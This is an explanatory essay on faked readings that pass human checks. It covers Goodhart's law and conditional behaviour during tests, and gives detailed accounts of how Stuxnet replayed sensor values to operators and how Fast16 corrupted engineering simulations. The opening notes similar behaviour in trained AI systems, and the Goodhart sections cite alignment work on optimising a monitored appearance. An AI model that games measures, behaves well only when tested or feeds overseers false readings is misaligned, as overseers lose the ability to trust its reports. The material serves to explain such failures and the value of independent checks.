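# Real-world cases of faked readings that passed human checks

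## What a faked reading is and what it means to pass a check

A faked reading is a figure, display, document or test result that someone has arranged to look normal while the thing it should report is in a different state. Saboteurs have shown faked readings to plant operators, a fund manager has shown them to investors, and officials have sent them to their own governments. Researchers have also documented similar behaviour in trained AI systems.

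In an invented example, a hospital keeps a tank of diesel for its emergency generator, and a float inside the tank moves a needle on the plant-room wall. The needle points to full, but the tank is empty because the contractor who supplies the diesel has sold it elsewhere and wedged the float at the top of its travel. Every morning the maintenance engineer looks at the needle and writes "full" in a log.

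The *underlying state* here is the amount of diesel in the tank, and the *reading* is the position of the needle. The engineer's log entry, a bank statement, a harvest return and a laboratory certificate are also readings, because people use them to judge something they do not observe directly. The *channel* is the route information takes from the underlying state to the person checking. Here it runs from the diesel through the float and the needle to the engineer's eye. A *check* is anything somebody does to find out whether a reading, or the state behind it, is as it should be. The morning glance is a weak check. An *independent check* uses a channel the faker does not control and does not share a source with the other checks. The engineer could make one by unscrewing the filler cap and lowering her own dipstick.

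Specialists in measurement use "reading" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes a reading, which is a property of the instrument once the measurement is over, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. For example, "the needle points to full" is a reading, and "the tank holds 2,000 litres" is an outcome. Inferring the outcome from the reading requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, its surroundings and its calibration. Engineers correct for known disturbances, such as a measuring rod lengthening in the heat. Those errors are unintended, whereas the contractor uses the wedge to defeat the assumption that the float is free to move, which is too basic for most people to write down.

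One account of reliability in the same entry makes the damage easy to state. An ammeter is reliable because its needle depends on the current: had the current been different, the needle would have stood elsewhere. The wedge cuts that dependence. The entry also gives a formula, from the measurement theorist Ludwik Finkelstein, for the information that a reading conveys about a state:

log [ p(state | reading) / p(state) ]

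Here p(state) is the probability of the state before anyone looks, and p(state | reading) is its probability given the reading. Suppose the tank is full on half of all days. With a working gauge, a needle at full makes it certain that the tank is full, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, and its base-2 logarithm is one bit. With the wedged gauge, the needle stands at full every day, so the probability stays at one half, the ratio is 1, and its logarithm is zero, even on days when the tank is full and the reading is true. The engineer believes that the gauge works, so she still ends up one bit more confident than the reading justifies.

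A faked reading differs from a missing one because it gives operators misplaced confidence. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a catalogue of attackers' techniques with separate entries for the two cases. *Loss of View* (2020) covers attacks that leave operators without readings, as in Poland in 2025, where attackers cut grid operators' view of a facility by wiping devices and damaging workstations. A blank screen at least gives operators a reason to investigate. *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers attacks in which the screen still shows readings, but the process may be in a very different condition. Operators then carry on, and MITRE warns that the commands they issue in good faith can themselves cause faults or catastrophic failures.

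### From the world to the reader

There are several stages between the diesel and the hospital's board: the world, a sensor, a stored record, a report, and a reader who acts on the report. Someone can fake the reading at any of these stages.

The contractor could fake the world by leaving the tank empty except for a narrow pipe of diesel directly under the filler cap. A dipstick comes up wet, and no instrument has malfunctioned. The contractor has changed only the small part of the world that the check touches. The wedged float is a fake at the sensor, and the record accurately stores its false signal. If the gauge also sends its level to a computer, the contractor could instead tamper with the record by editing the stored values or showing last month's values on the screen again. Showing earlier, genuine readings in place of current ones is called *replay*, and MITRE lists it among the methods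 of Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked industrial equipment. A supervisor fakes the report when he writes "full" in the monthly return above a log that shows "empty". At the last stage, somebody gives the board a forged return in place of the real one, or pays the reader to accept what he is given.

The stage matters because a check can expose only what went wrong after the point where it gets its information. Comparing the monthly return with the log exposes the supervisor but misses the wedge. Dipping the tank exposes the wedge but not the pipe under the cap. If the problem is at the float, an auditor can compare a hundred returns with a hundred logs and still learn nothing about how much diesel is in the tank.

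### Three kinds of fake

Cutting across these stages is a distinction about what exactly is false.

Some fakes, including the wedge, replay and forgery, are *false readings of the present state*. A forger has to invent values, which may be too smooth or too round. Replayed values are real past readings presented as current, so they have natural jitter and each one would pass a plausibility test.

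A contractor could instead leave the gauge in working order, fill the tank on the morning of the annual inspection and drain it that evening. The inspector dips the tank and correctly finds diesel, but she is wrong to infer that the tank holds diesel for the rest of the year. This is *conditional behaviour*, which means behaving well only when a test seems to be under way, so that the test yields a *true reading of an unrepresentative state*. Volkswagen's emissions software worked this way. Unlike a wedge or a replay, conditional behaviour requires the faker, or the faker's machine, to know or guess when a test is happening.

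The last kind is a *false report by the person who was supposed to measure*. The engineer writes "full" without going downstairs to check. Nobody has to tamper with a sensor, because the log relies on her report. This may be the easiest kind of fake when a person's word is the only measurement, as when a village official reports the size of a harvest.

Different kinds of faked readings need different checks. A colleague who measures the tank with a dipstick on an ordinary day will catch both the wedge and the invented log entry. But if a contractor fills the tank for the annual inspection, the dipstick will show a full tank that day, so catching him requires an unannounced visit. Real frauds often combine the kinds, for example by using a forged document to support a false report.

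### When a second check adds something

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that justifying a belief means appealing to something independent of it. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012) summarizes his comparison to a man who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. The copies would agree whether the headline was true or false.

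A second display in the hospital's control room, driven by the same float as the first, adds no independent evidence about the diesel level. People have good reason to trust agreement between instruments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its discussion of realism about measurement, different procedures tend to give similar results because they respond to the same facts. But these two displays agree because they share a float, and they would still agree whatever the diesel level was.

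Avoiding a common source is only half of the definition. The result must also reach the checker through a channel that the person who might fake it doesn't control. Suppose the hospital asks the contractor to dip the tank and phone in the result. The dipstick doesn't depend on the float, but the hospital still relies on the contractor to report the number truthfully. MITRE advises plant operators to validate data from the primary channel over a separate means of communication, which helps against an intruder who controls only the primary channel.

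A check is therefore independent only relative to a particular faker. If the engineer dips the tank herself, her log is independent evidence against the contractor but no evidence against her. An independent check can also fail. An inspector who arrives on an announced date with her own dipstick meets both halves of the definition, but she will still be deceived if someone filled the tank that morning.

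### Goodhart's law

The contractor wedged the float because the hospital paid him based on the gauge's reading. A measure tends to become less reliable when people are rewarded for meeting it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, a term that comes from monetary policy.

In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a target to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures banks had targeted. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some general weakening, but hardly why the targeted measures did worst. Goodhart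 told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its own research traces the first mention of the law to his conference paper on British monetary management. He meant it as a humorous aside based on limited observation. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

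Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stressed that these regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A gauge tracks diesel very well in a hospital where nobody's pay depends on the reading. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it. This gives them a reason not to check closely, and they may tolerate even manipulation they have noticed so that they can claim success.

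Goodhart's law covers much more than faking. Radix UK's *Big data* compares front-line staff under targets to teachers who teach to the test: they learn, without necessarily faking anything, to make the numbers look better. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises and which carry over easily to a company that owns many tanks:

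- *Regressional*: measure and goal differ a little, so the tank with the highest reading owes part of its rank to a generous gauge.
- *Extremal*: the gauge is accurate over the usual range and goes wrong near the top, where managers now keep their tanks.
- *Causal*: well-stocked depots have thick log books, because deliveries fill both, and head office orders everyone to write more. The tanks do not get any fuller.
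- *Adversarial*: somebody sets out to game the measure, and wedges the float.

Only the adversarial type requires someone to fake the reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional type as probably the easiest to beat, since ordinary statistics can correct for a known imperfection in the measure. Correcting for a faker is harder, because the faker can adapt to the correction.

If M is the measured level, G the true level and ξ the discrepancy, then M = G + ξ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that how much harm the pressure does depends critically on how often ξ takes extreme values. If every gauge is within a centimetre or two of the truth, the tank with the highest M will also be one of the fullest. If most gauges are exact but one in fifty sticks at the top, a company that rewards the highest readings will mostly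 reward stuck gauges. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak where pushing the measure further is useless to the goal, and strong where it harms the goal. Earlier proofs had assumed that goal and discrepancy vary independently. A wedged float breaks that assumption, because the discrepancy grows as the tank empties. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption and found that such dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect so long as extreme values of both quantities are rare. For discrepancies with frequent extremes, they constructed a case in which over-optimization occurs.

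This mathematics doesn't require anyone to intend a deception. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, gives the version closest to the tank example. When a measure leaves out something that matters to the goal, pressure on the measure can sacrifice any amount of that thing for a tiny gain in the score. The *monitored appearance* is everything the checkers look at, as opposed to what they care about. If a hospital looks only at the needle on a gauge, the diesel is outside the monitored appearance, and the contractor can sell all of it without lowering the score.

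### Outcomes that look alike

Two hospitals could have identical fuel gauge readings, logs and monthly returns even though one has 2,000 litres of diesel and the other has none. Neither hospital's checks would reveal the difference, so a contract that pays on those checks would pay both contractors the same. Anyone who knew the facts would still prefer the hospital with fuel, especially a patient whose ventilator would depend on it in a power cut.

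A hospital wants diesel in its tank, and a full reading on the gauge is only a sign of it. The hospital prefers a full tank to a faked reading largely because the difference will usually show in the next power cut. But even if the mains supply never fails in the life of the building, the hospital has paid for diesel it did not get, and its patients have lived with a danger that its managers believed they had removed.

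Wittgenstein discussed a similar question about pain. His imagined critic presses him to admit a difference between pain behaviour with pain and the same behaviour without it, and in Hauptli's notes he replies, "What greater difference could there be?" Pain also raises puzzles about what one person can know of another's sensations, but diesel does not. It is hidden only from people who check through certain channels, and anyone who drains the tank will find out how much there is. Defining the fuel level as whatever the gauge shows would eliminate any difference between the two, but it would also make it impossible to explain what it means for a gauge to be wrong. This is one of the realist arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

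"Passed every check" can only mean every check that somebody made at the time, because each documented case was exposed later, whether by a whistle-blower, a rush of withdrawals, or a test that nobody had thought to do before. Fakes that were never exposed left no case to study, so the known cases cannot show how often faking succeeds, and they may make checkers look more effective than they are. A pass also depends on the checks as much as on the fake. An engineer who looked at a needle every morning missed the wedged float, which anyone who unscrewed the cap would have found.

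## Stuxnet and the recorded sensor values shown to plant operators

Attackers built Stuxnet to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The software took over the industrial computers that ran the plant's valves and motors. While the equipment ran dangerously, the readings on the operators' screens stayed normal. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, cited participants who described an American programme code-named Olympic Games. CyberScoop, a news site, wrote in 2025 that independent reports name both the American and Israeli governments.

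Researchers found two attacks in Stuxnet's code. An early version, which somebody uploaded to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure. Versions from 2009 onwards changed the speed at which the centrifuges spun. Stuxnet's best-known feature, its replay of recorded sensor values, comes from the valve attack. Analysts disagree about whether the speed attack also used replay.

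Researchers worked from Stuxnet's code, so they know what it would make a centrifuge do and what it would send to a screen, but they know much less about what happened at the plant. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist, pointed out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that no information was available on how many controllers the code had infected.

### Cascades, controllers and displays

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, so fast that it separates into two streams, one slightly richer and one slightly poorer in the isotope that reactors and weapons need. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a *cascade*. Physicists worked out decades ago that a cascade performs better with several centrifuges side by side at each step than with all of them in single file. Each group is called a *stage*, and its centrifuges share the same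 pipes for incoming gas, enriched gas (the product) and depleted gas (the tails). The Langner Group's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) describes the cascades at Natanz, which each had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, the widest, with 24 centrifuges, and the stages narrowed towards both ends.

A *controller* is an industrial computer with no screen or keyboard. It repeatedly reads the sensors, stores their latest values in its memory, runs its program, and sends commands to valves or motors. The *operator's display* runs on an ordinary computer that gets its numbers from the controller's memory and has no connection of its own to the pipes. Anyone who could alter that memory could therefore alter what the operators saw. At Natanz, one large Siemens controller could control the valves and read the pressure sensors of six cascades, or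 984 centrifuges.

The centrifuges were IR-1s, an obsolete design that, according to Langner, Iran never managed to run reliably. Because they broke so often, Iran built what Langner calls the Cascade Protection System to keep enrichment going. When a sensor on a centrifuge detects dangerous vibration, three fast valves cut that centrifuge off from the pipes so the rest of the cascade can keep running. If several centrifuges in one stage go out of service, the pressure in the others rises, so each stage also has an exhaust valve that releases gas above a set pressure. The display shows a green dot for a running centrifuge and a grey dot for one that has been cut off. Official photographs from President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 show a screen with two grey dots, which suggests that the plant's staff did not consider them an embarrassment.

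### The valve attack

The valve attack used the protection system's own valves to do the damage. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, reconstructed it from the 2007 sample for Symantec, an American security company. By their account the code went through these steps:

1. *Wait.* The code checked that the plant had settled into steady operation, which could take about 30 days. Certain valves had to hold their positions over 300 successive snapshots, and most of the related pressures had to lie in an expected range. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.
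2. *Record.* It copied the incoming sensor values 21 times, one second apart.
3. *Close the valves.* It began to play the copies back and shut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of six cascades. The two stages at each end closed completely, so gas could not leave. Stage 10 stayed fully open, so gas kept coming in.
4. *Let the pressure build.* This lasted up to about two hours, or until the pressure near stage 10 passed five times its expected value.
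5. *Finish.* It opened nearly all the valves that serve whole stages, waited about three minutes, blocked every further change for another seven, and returned to the first step.

The long wait probably helped the recording as well as the sabotage. Values copied during a start-up or a breakdown would have looked wrong when replayed for two hours. Even with steady values, the loop would repeat more than 300 times in those two hours. A computer that compared second-by-second records could have found the repetition, but a person glancing at the numbers would have been unlikely to notice it. If the code failed to capture a proper normal pressure, it used values its programmers had written in beforehand, so that part of the display would have shown made-up readings instead of recorded ones.

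The recorded values went to the plant's own control program as well as to the operators. Langner describes how the attackers' code sat between the electrical signals and that program, and usually passed the signals through unchanged. During an attack, the legitimate program kept running, but it received the recorded inputs and its commands no longer affected the valves. Those inputs showed no high pressure, so alarm software that relied on them did not react. McDonald and colleagues likewise write that the replay kept both "systems and technicians" from noticing. Studying the screen more closely would not have helped an operator, and an extra alarm in the same program would not have gone off either.

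Each exhaust valve had its own pressure controller, which did not rely on the recording. It read the stage's pressure sensor and would have opened the valve as the pressure rose. Langner assumes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the controller's calibration, the setting that converts the sensor's electrical signal into a pressure, so that every signal counted as normal pressure and the valve stayed shut. He argues that they also had to recalibrate the sensors on the main feed, product and tails pipes, which would otherwise have automatically closed the main feed valves and triggered an alarm. The pressure controllers could not serve as an independent check on the main controller because it could rewrite their settings.

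Meanwhile, the malicious code kept reading the true pressures because its rule for when to stop depended on them. An infected controller therefore held both the true and the recorded values but passed on only the recorded ones.

Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. According to McDonald and colleagues, pressure at five times normal could do serious harm and might turn the gas solid. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) supports this with a rough calculation. Gas pressure at the wall of an IR-1 centrifuge is normally perhaps 20 to 30 torr, so five times normal would be 100 to 150 torr. The gas solidifies at about 130 torr at room temperature. Solid deposits on the wall of the spinning rotor can unbalance it and wreck the centrifuge. The Institute thought that one attack might destroy up to 30 centrifuges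 in a cascade if those in the feed stage survived.

Langner thinks the attackers took care not to fill hundreds of centrifuges with solid material at once, because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the code monitored pressure closely so that it could strain the rotors repeatedly, making them wear out early and often fail at times when the code was not straining them.

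Nobody outside the operation has established whether the valve attack worked. The Institute found that up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, close to its prediction of 18 percent, but said incompetent operation could also explain this. By 2009 the attackers had changed their method. The Institute concludes that they wanted to destroy more machines. Langner leaves open whether the first attack had been too destructive or had achieved nothing, or whether somebody wanted to try something new.

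### The speed attack

Later versions of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuge motors. Each centrifuge at Natanz had its own motor, whose speed depended on the frequency of the current it received, and a smaller Siemens controller set that frequency for all 164 motors in a cascade. The February 2011 edition of Symantec's Stuxnet dossier describes a repeating cycle. The code monitored normal speeds for about 13 days, commanded 1,410 hertz, and then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it commanded 2 hertz, followed by 1,064 hertz, which is roughly the normal frequency. After another 27 days it started again with 1,410 hertz.

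Langner gives the same sequence in revolutions per minute (rpm). The first run raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 rpm and lasted 15 minutes, including the time to accelerate. The second, about a month later, slowed the centrifuges to 120 rpm and brought them back up in 50 minutes.

Both the speed-up and the slowdown could break a rotor. Albright and Stricker (2010) calculated in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* that at 1,410 hertz the wall of the rotor would move at 443 metres per second, about the limit its aluminium can withstand. Slowing down is dangerous because an IR-1 runs above certain critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates. The rotor has to pass through these speeds on the way down and again on the way up, and it can break each time.

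However, 84,600 and 120 are the speeds Stuxnet commanded, and the centrifuges may never have reached them. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) write in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the slower run might have ended before the frequency had dropped by even 200 hertz. Langner also doubts that the first run destroyed most of the centrifuges, because the attackers would then have had little use for the second.

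Albright and Stricker add that the code switched off the motor control system's own warnings and safety functions before it changed the speed. The code did not affect the Cascade Protection System, which would still have shut off any centrifuge that broke. A small piece of code from the earlier attack could have disabled that system too, and Langner takes its absence as a further sign that the attackers did not want mass destruction.

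### The dispute over the speed display

According to Symantec's dossier, the code recorded the motors' normal frequencies and played them back during the sabotage to WinCC, the Siemens software that monitors such equipment. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, only the valve attack used replay, and the method would not have worked on the smaller controller. He says the speed attack suspended the plant's control program, which normally reads each motor's speed and updates the number in the controller's memory. The number then stopped changing, so any display that read it kept showing the speed from before the attack.

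This would have been enough, because a centrifuge's speed hardly ever changes and operators expect to see a constant value. The valve attack needed a recording because pressures fluctuate, and a pressure that stayed perfectly still for an hour might have made an operator suspicious.

The two accounts conflict less than Langner's wording suggests. Symantec placed the playback in a Windows software library that other programs used to communicate with the controller, while Langner's explanation concerns the controller's memory. He shows that the attackers could have managed without a recording of speeds, but not that Symantec misread the library. In both accounts, the plant's own program stopped during the attack and the display showed normal speeds. Those speeds would have been a replayed recording in Symantec's account and something closer to a reading that had stopped updating in Langner's.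 MITRE's listing of replay among Stuxnet's methods is correct for the valve attack under either account.

Operators may not have had much of a display for Stuxnet to fake. Langner found no WinCC screen in pictures and video of the control rooms, although he allows that the plant might have had such screens elsewhere, for instance on panels in the cascade hall.

The attackers also falsified what engineers saw when they read a program back from a controller to inspect it. The library that Symantec examined returned a cleaned copy of the program and left the attackers' additions out of the list of the controller's contents. Engineers at Natanz who suspected a controller would therefore have found nothing wrong with its program.

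### Damage that looked like ordinary breakdowns

Software could not hide broken centrifuges from the staff who had to replace them, but the attackers relied on the staff being used to replacing them. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body whose inspectors visited the plant, told Albright and colleagues that up to ten percent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a year. The plant had 8,692 of them installed at its peak in November 2009, so at that rate it would have lost about 70 a month without sabotage. It also had plenty of spares. By Langner's figures, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock.

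A grey dot on the screen was therefore a true reading for which the staff already had an explanation. They could see that a centrifuge had failed, but its pressure and speed readings, which might have helped them find out why, looked normal, so a bad rotor was a sensible diagnosis. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, and he thinks the attackers set out to disguise the damage as poor reliability. If many rotors had broken at once, the engineers would have faced the kind of unexplained fault that their profession calls "chasing a demon in the machine". In a 2012 interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Sanger said that for the first couple of years the Iranians did not really know they were under attack and saw only that their centrifuges were failing.

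The attack still left signs that staff could have noticed. The motors of a whole cascade, and possibly of six cascades at once, changed speed together, and Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall would have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection. The controllers could not mask this sound. The speed attack also stopped the plant's control program for up to an hour, which an engineer could have discovered with standard diagnostic tools. And if the plant used WinCC, the infected monitoring computer asked the controllers every five seconds for data that had no legitimate purpose. Langner's team saw this traffic in its laboratory and believes that anyone at Natanz who had examined it thoroughly would have realised within hours that something was wrong. But the display showed normal speeds, which gave staff no reason to investigate.

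### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright and colleagues. They had no access to the plant's records, so they worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The IAEA's counts of cascades did not depend on data from the infected controllers.

Module A26, one section of the plant, held 18 cascades. Iran was feeding gas into 12 of them in June 2009, 10 in August and 6 in November. The IAEA's February 2010 report showed that Iran had disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of the 18. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that these had broken. That was more than expected, even given the IR-1's poor record. The 11 cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, so by this estimate only some of the disconnected machines had broken.

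Albright and colleagues presented the link between the broken centrifuges and Stuxnet as a further inference. Two pieces of evidence support it. The commanded frequencies fit the IR-1 closely, and the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". However, the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the types of motor power supply that the code looked for. They also did not rule out that a batch of badly made centrifuges had failed together, though they thought this less likely because it would not explain why the machines in A26 had taken so long to fail.

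Iranian officials played down the damage. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", and Salehi said that vigilance had prevented any harm. The extent of the damage is hard to judge from the plant's output, because production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when many cascades went out of service, but remained far below what the centrifuges should have delivered.

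At the end of 2010, The Langner Group expected that Stuxnet had already damaged many more centrifuges than the Institute's figure suggested, but three years later Langner wrote that any problems visible in the IAEA's reports for 2009 could, in theory, have had a completely different cause. International Business Times reported that the last of a series of attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges a few weeks after Stuxnet was detected, which would mean the summer of 2010. The disconnections in A26 already appear in the IAEA's February 2010 report, so either the two accounts describe different events or one has the wrong date.

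Estimates of the wider effect also vary. Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which the Institute says that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

### Discovery in 2010

The code reached the isolated plant on portable computers and memory sticks, most likely those of contractors. Later versions could also copy themselves from one computer to another, which made them far easier to notice. On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported a new malicious program because it exploited a flaw in Windows in an unusual way. The report did not mention centrifuges. By late September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of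 them in Iran.

Sanger's sources blamed a programming error for the code's escape from Natanz. Langner considers the usual version of this story technically impossible, because an infected controller did not contain the parts of the code that spread it. He suspects the attackers had stopped worrying much about detection by then.

Outsiders then worked out the program's purpose in stages. In August Symantec reported that Stuxnet could place hidden code on industrial controllers, and in November the company narrowed the target to motors running at the speeds of a gas centrifuge. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no tests of its own in 2010 and had instead followed the findings of Langner's group.

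The valve attack took longer to understand. *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* explains that Symantec did not at first publish how the attack worked because its code was disabled in the versions that circulated in 2010. In its February 2011 dossier, Symantec still judged the code unfinished. A complete version had been in the virus-scanning service's collection since November 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it as Stuxnet until McDonald and colleagues published their analysis in February 2013.

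## Fast16 and the falsified results of engineering simulations

Fast16, another piece of sabotage software, also sat in a public malware collection for years before anyone understood it. It altered the results of engineering simulations, and its main files carry build dates from the summer of 2005. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, released the first public explanation, *fast16* (2026), in April. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two of the programs that the malware altered. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), by the journalist Kim Zetter, reported the same day how Symantec's researchers and the physicist David Albright interpreted the code.

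A simulation program calculates, in many small steps, how something such as a car body would respond to a force. Its output is a reading of how a design would behave if built. A simulation can be wrong by accident, for example if its equations describe a material badly, but Fast16 put a deliberate error into the calculation.

### How it altered a program

Fast16 installed a driver, a low-level part of Windows, between the disk and the rest of the computer. Whenever the computer loaded a program, the driver compared the code with 101 rules and replaced some of the instructions in memory where it found matching patterns, without needing to change the program's file on the disk. If an engineer had suspected a damaged copy and reinstalled the software, the driver would have altered the new copy too.

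Most of the replacement instructions only redirected the program, but one block scaled the numbers in three of the program's internal tables. SentinelLABS recognised that this had no use in spying or theft. Because the code did not name the program it was meant for, the team searched a large collection of software from the period for the same patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more of them, and they were specialised tools for civil engineering and physics.

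The best matches in April were LS-DYNA, which engineers use for crash tests among other things, a structural engineering package called PKPM, and MOHID, which models bodies of water. Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA and added AUTODYN, a similar program. SentinelLABS has since ruled out PKPM and MOHID. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*, a repost of a SentinelLABS article from July, explains that the rules produced a meaningful sequence of changes in LS-DYNA but only haphazard fragments in those two programs, often because they had matched generic code.

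### One kind of simulation

LS-DYNA and AUTODYN have many ordinary uses, and Fast16 did not interfere with them. According to Symantec, the code for LS-DYNA first checked which mathematical model the user had chosen for a material. It made changes only if the model was one of three that describe high explosives, and only after the simulation had reached a particular stage. The code for AUTODYN made similar checks.

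This would have defeated an obvious way of testing the software. An engineer who doubts a simulation program can give it a problem with a known answer, such as a standard crash, and check the result. On an infected computer the result would have been correct, and the engineer would have gone back to the explosives work with more confidence in the program. Fast16 interfered with so few jobs that a test was unlikely to be one of them, so it did not need to detect tests.

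### How large the changes were

News reports about Fast16 often cite a figure of 1 to 5 percent. This range comes from Albright, whose institute estimated the damage at Natanz, and not from analysis of the code. He told Zero Day that a reduction of that size would probably not have looked unusual to engineers on a graph.

Symantec found three methods of alteration in the code, all of which could reduce values by far more than 5 percent. One abruptly cut the values to a small fraction of what they should have been. The other two started from no reduction and increased it steadily as the simulation advanced, so the graph had no sudden drop. If a run had reached the end of the code's range, the mildest setting would have removed more than half of the true value and the most severe nearly all of it. A run that stopped earlier would have shown a smaller reduction. For example, if the code was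 set to remove 90 percent by the end of its range and the simulation got only a twentieth of the way there, a steady increase would have produced a reduction of 4.5 percent. Albright's estimate is therefore compatible with the two gradual methods early in their range, but not with the abrupt one.

A small reduction can make a design appear to miss a threshold that it actually meets. If a design achieves 102 percent of what it needs, a 3 percent cut makes it appear to achieve just under 99 percent. Engineers expect near misses, so a result like that gives them little reason to suspect the computer.

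Symantec is less sure than Albright that the false values would have looked normal. Fast16 changed individual outputs but left related quantities alone. Because the quantities in a simulation depend on one another, an expert might have noticed that the numbers were inconsistent, even if the graphs looked reasonable to a layman. The altered values could also feed back into the rest of the model and make later results stranger. If they did, an infected computer, unlike a Stuxnet controller, would have held no complete set of true values to recover.

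### The second computer

When a result looks wrong, a sensible engineer runs the same calculation on another computer. If the answers differ, one of the machines has a fault. If they agree, the engineer can stop worrying about the machines and look for the problem in the design.

Fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a simulation on a second computer was likely to run into the same fault. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who helped work out what the code did, told an American radio reporter that the engineer would get "the right wrong answer" there too (Fountain, 2026, *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear*). The matching results would have led the engineer to suspect the design.

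Unlike the two hospital displays wired to one float, two office computers are separate machines, each with its own processor and copy of the software. Checking one against the other was therefore an independent check when the engineers set up their network. The attackers later introduced the same fault into both, so the check was no longer independent, though nothing had visibly changed.

Engineers could also have tried a different version of the program. Symantec found code in Fast16 for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and support for an older version appears to have been added after support for a newer one. From this order, Symantec guesses that users noticed something odd and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then extended Fast16 to cover it. If so, the attackers knew which software their targets were using and could respond when the targets changed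 it.

Some checks would still have worked. SentinelLABS points out that verifying the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage, and Symantec found that Fast16 was not supposed to leave the target's network. A computer outside that network would probably have given the true answer, although a secret weapons programme has good reasons not to take its calculations elsewhere. Fast16 also normally refused to install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products, so such a computer might have stayed clean and produced different results from the infected ones. Comparing two versions of the simulation software might also have helped, because the size of the reduction varied between versions and two infected versions could have given different wrong answers.

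The most independent check on a simulation is a physical experiment, such as crashing a real car to test a crash simulation. Albright believes that Iran, the suspected target, continued its weapons research after 2003 on a much smaller scale and only with computer simulations. If he is right, the engineers had no experiments to compare with the false results.

### Success that looked like failure

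Faked readings usually make a bad state look good, as Stuxnet's did, but Zero Day reports that Fast16's false values made a successful design look like a failure. Engineers would then have tried to fix a design that needed no fixing, and each new run would have appeared to fail again. Albright thinks this would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale. He highly doubts that the false numbers would have led anyone to build something that exploded in an unintended way.

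A false failure can be harder to detect than a false success. A power cut exposes a tank falsely reported as full, but if a simulation wrongly rejects a design, the engineers probably won't build it and will never see it work. Bad results do make people investigate, so the attackers had to make sure that investigators would look for a different cause. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that people in 2005 still mostly trusted computers, which would have helped the attackers.

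However, the evidence that Fast16 hid success is weaker than Zero Day's account suggests. Zero Day attributes the account to Thakur and his colleague Eric Chien, but Symantec's own publication leaves open whether users saw failure in place of success, success in place of failure, or merely odd results. Symantec also tested one of the methods, and the altered run showed the material compressing more than it really would. An engineer hoping for strong compression would take that as good news. In April, before anyone had confirmed the target software, SentinelLABS also thought that the errors might degrade real equipment over time or contribute to a catastrophe, which would require engineers to trust a bad result. The code did lower certain numbers, but whether that made a design look worse depends on which outputs the engineers looked at and what they were trying to achieve. Nobody has published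 the engineers' work.

### Nine years in a public collection

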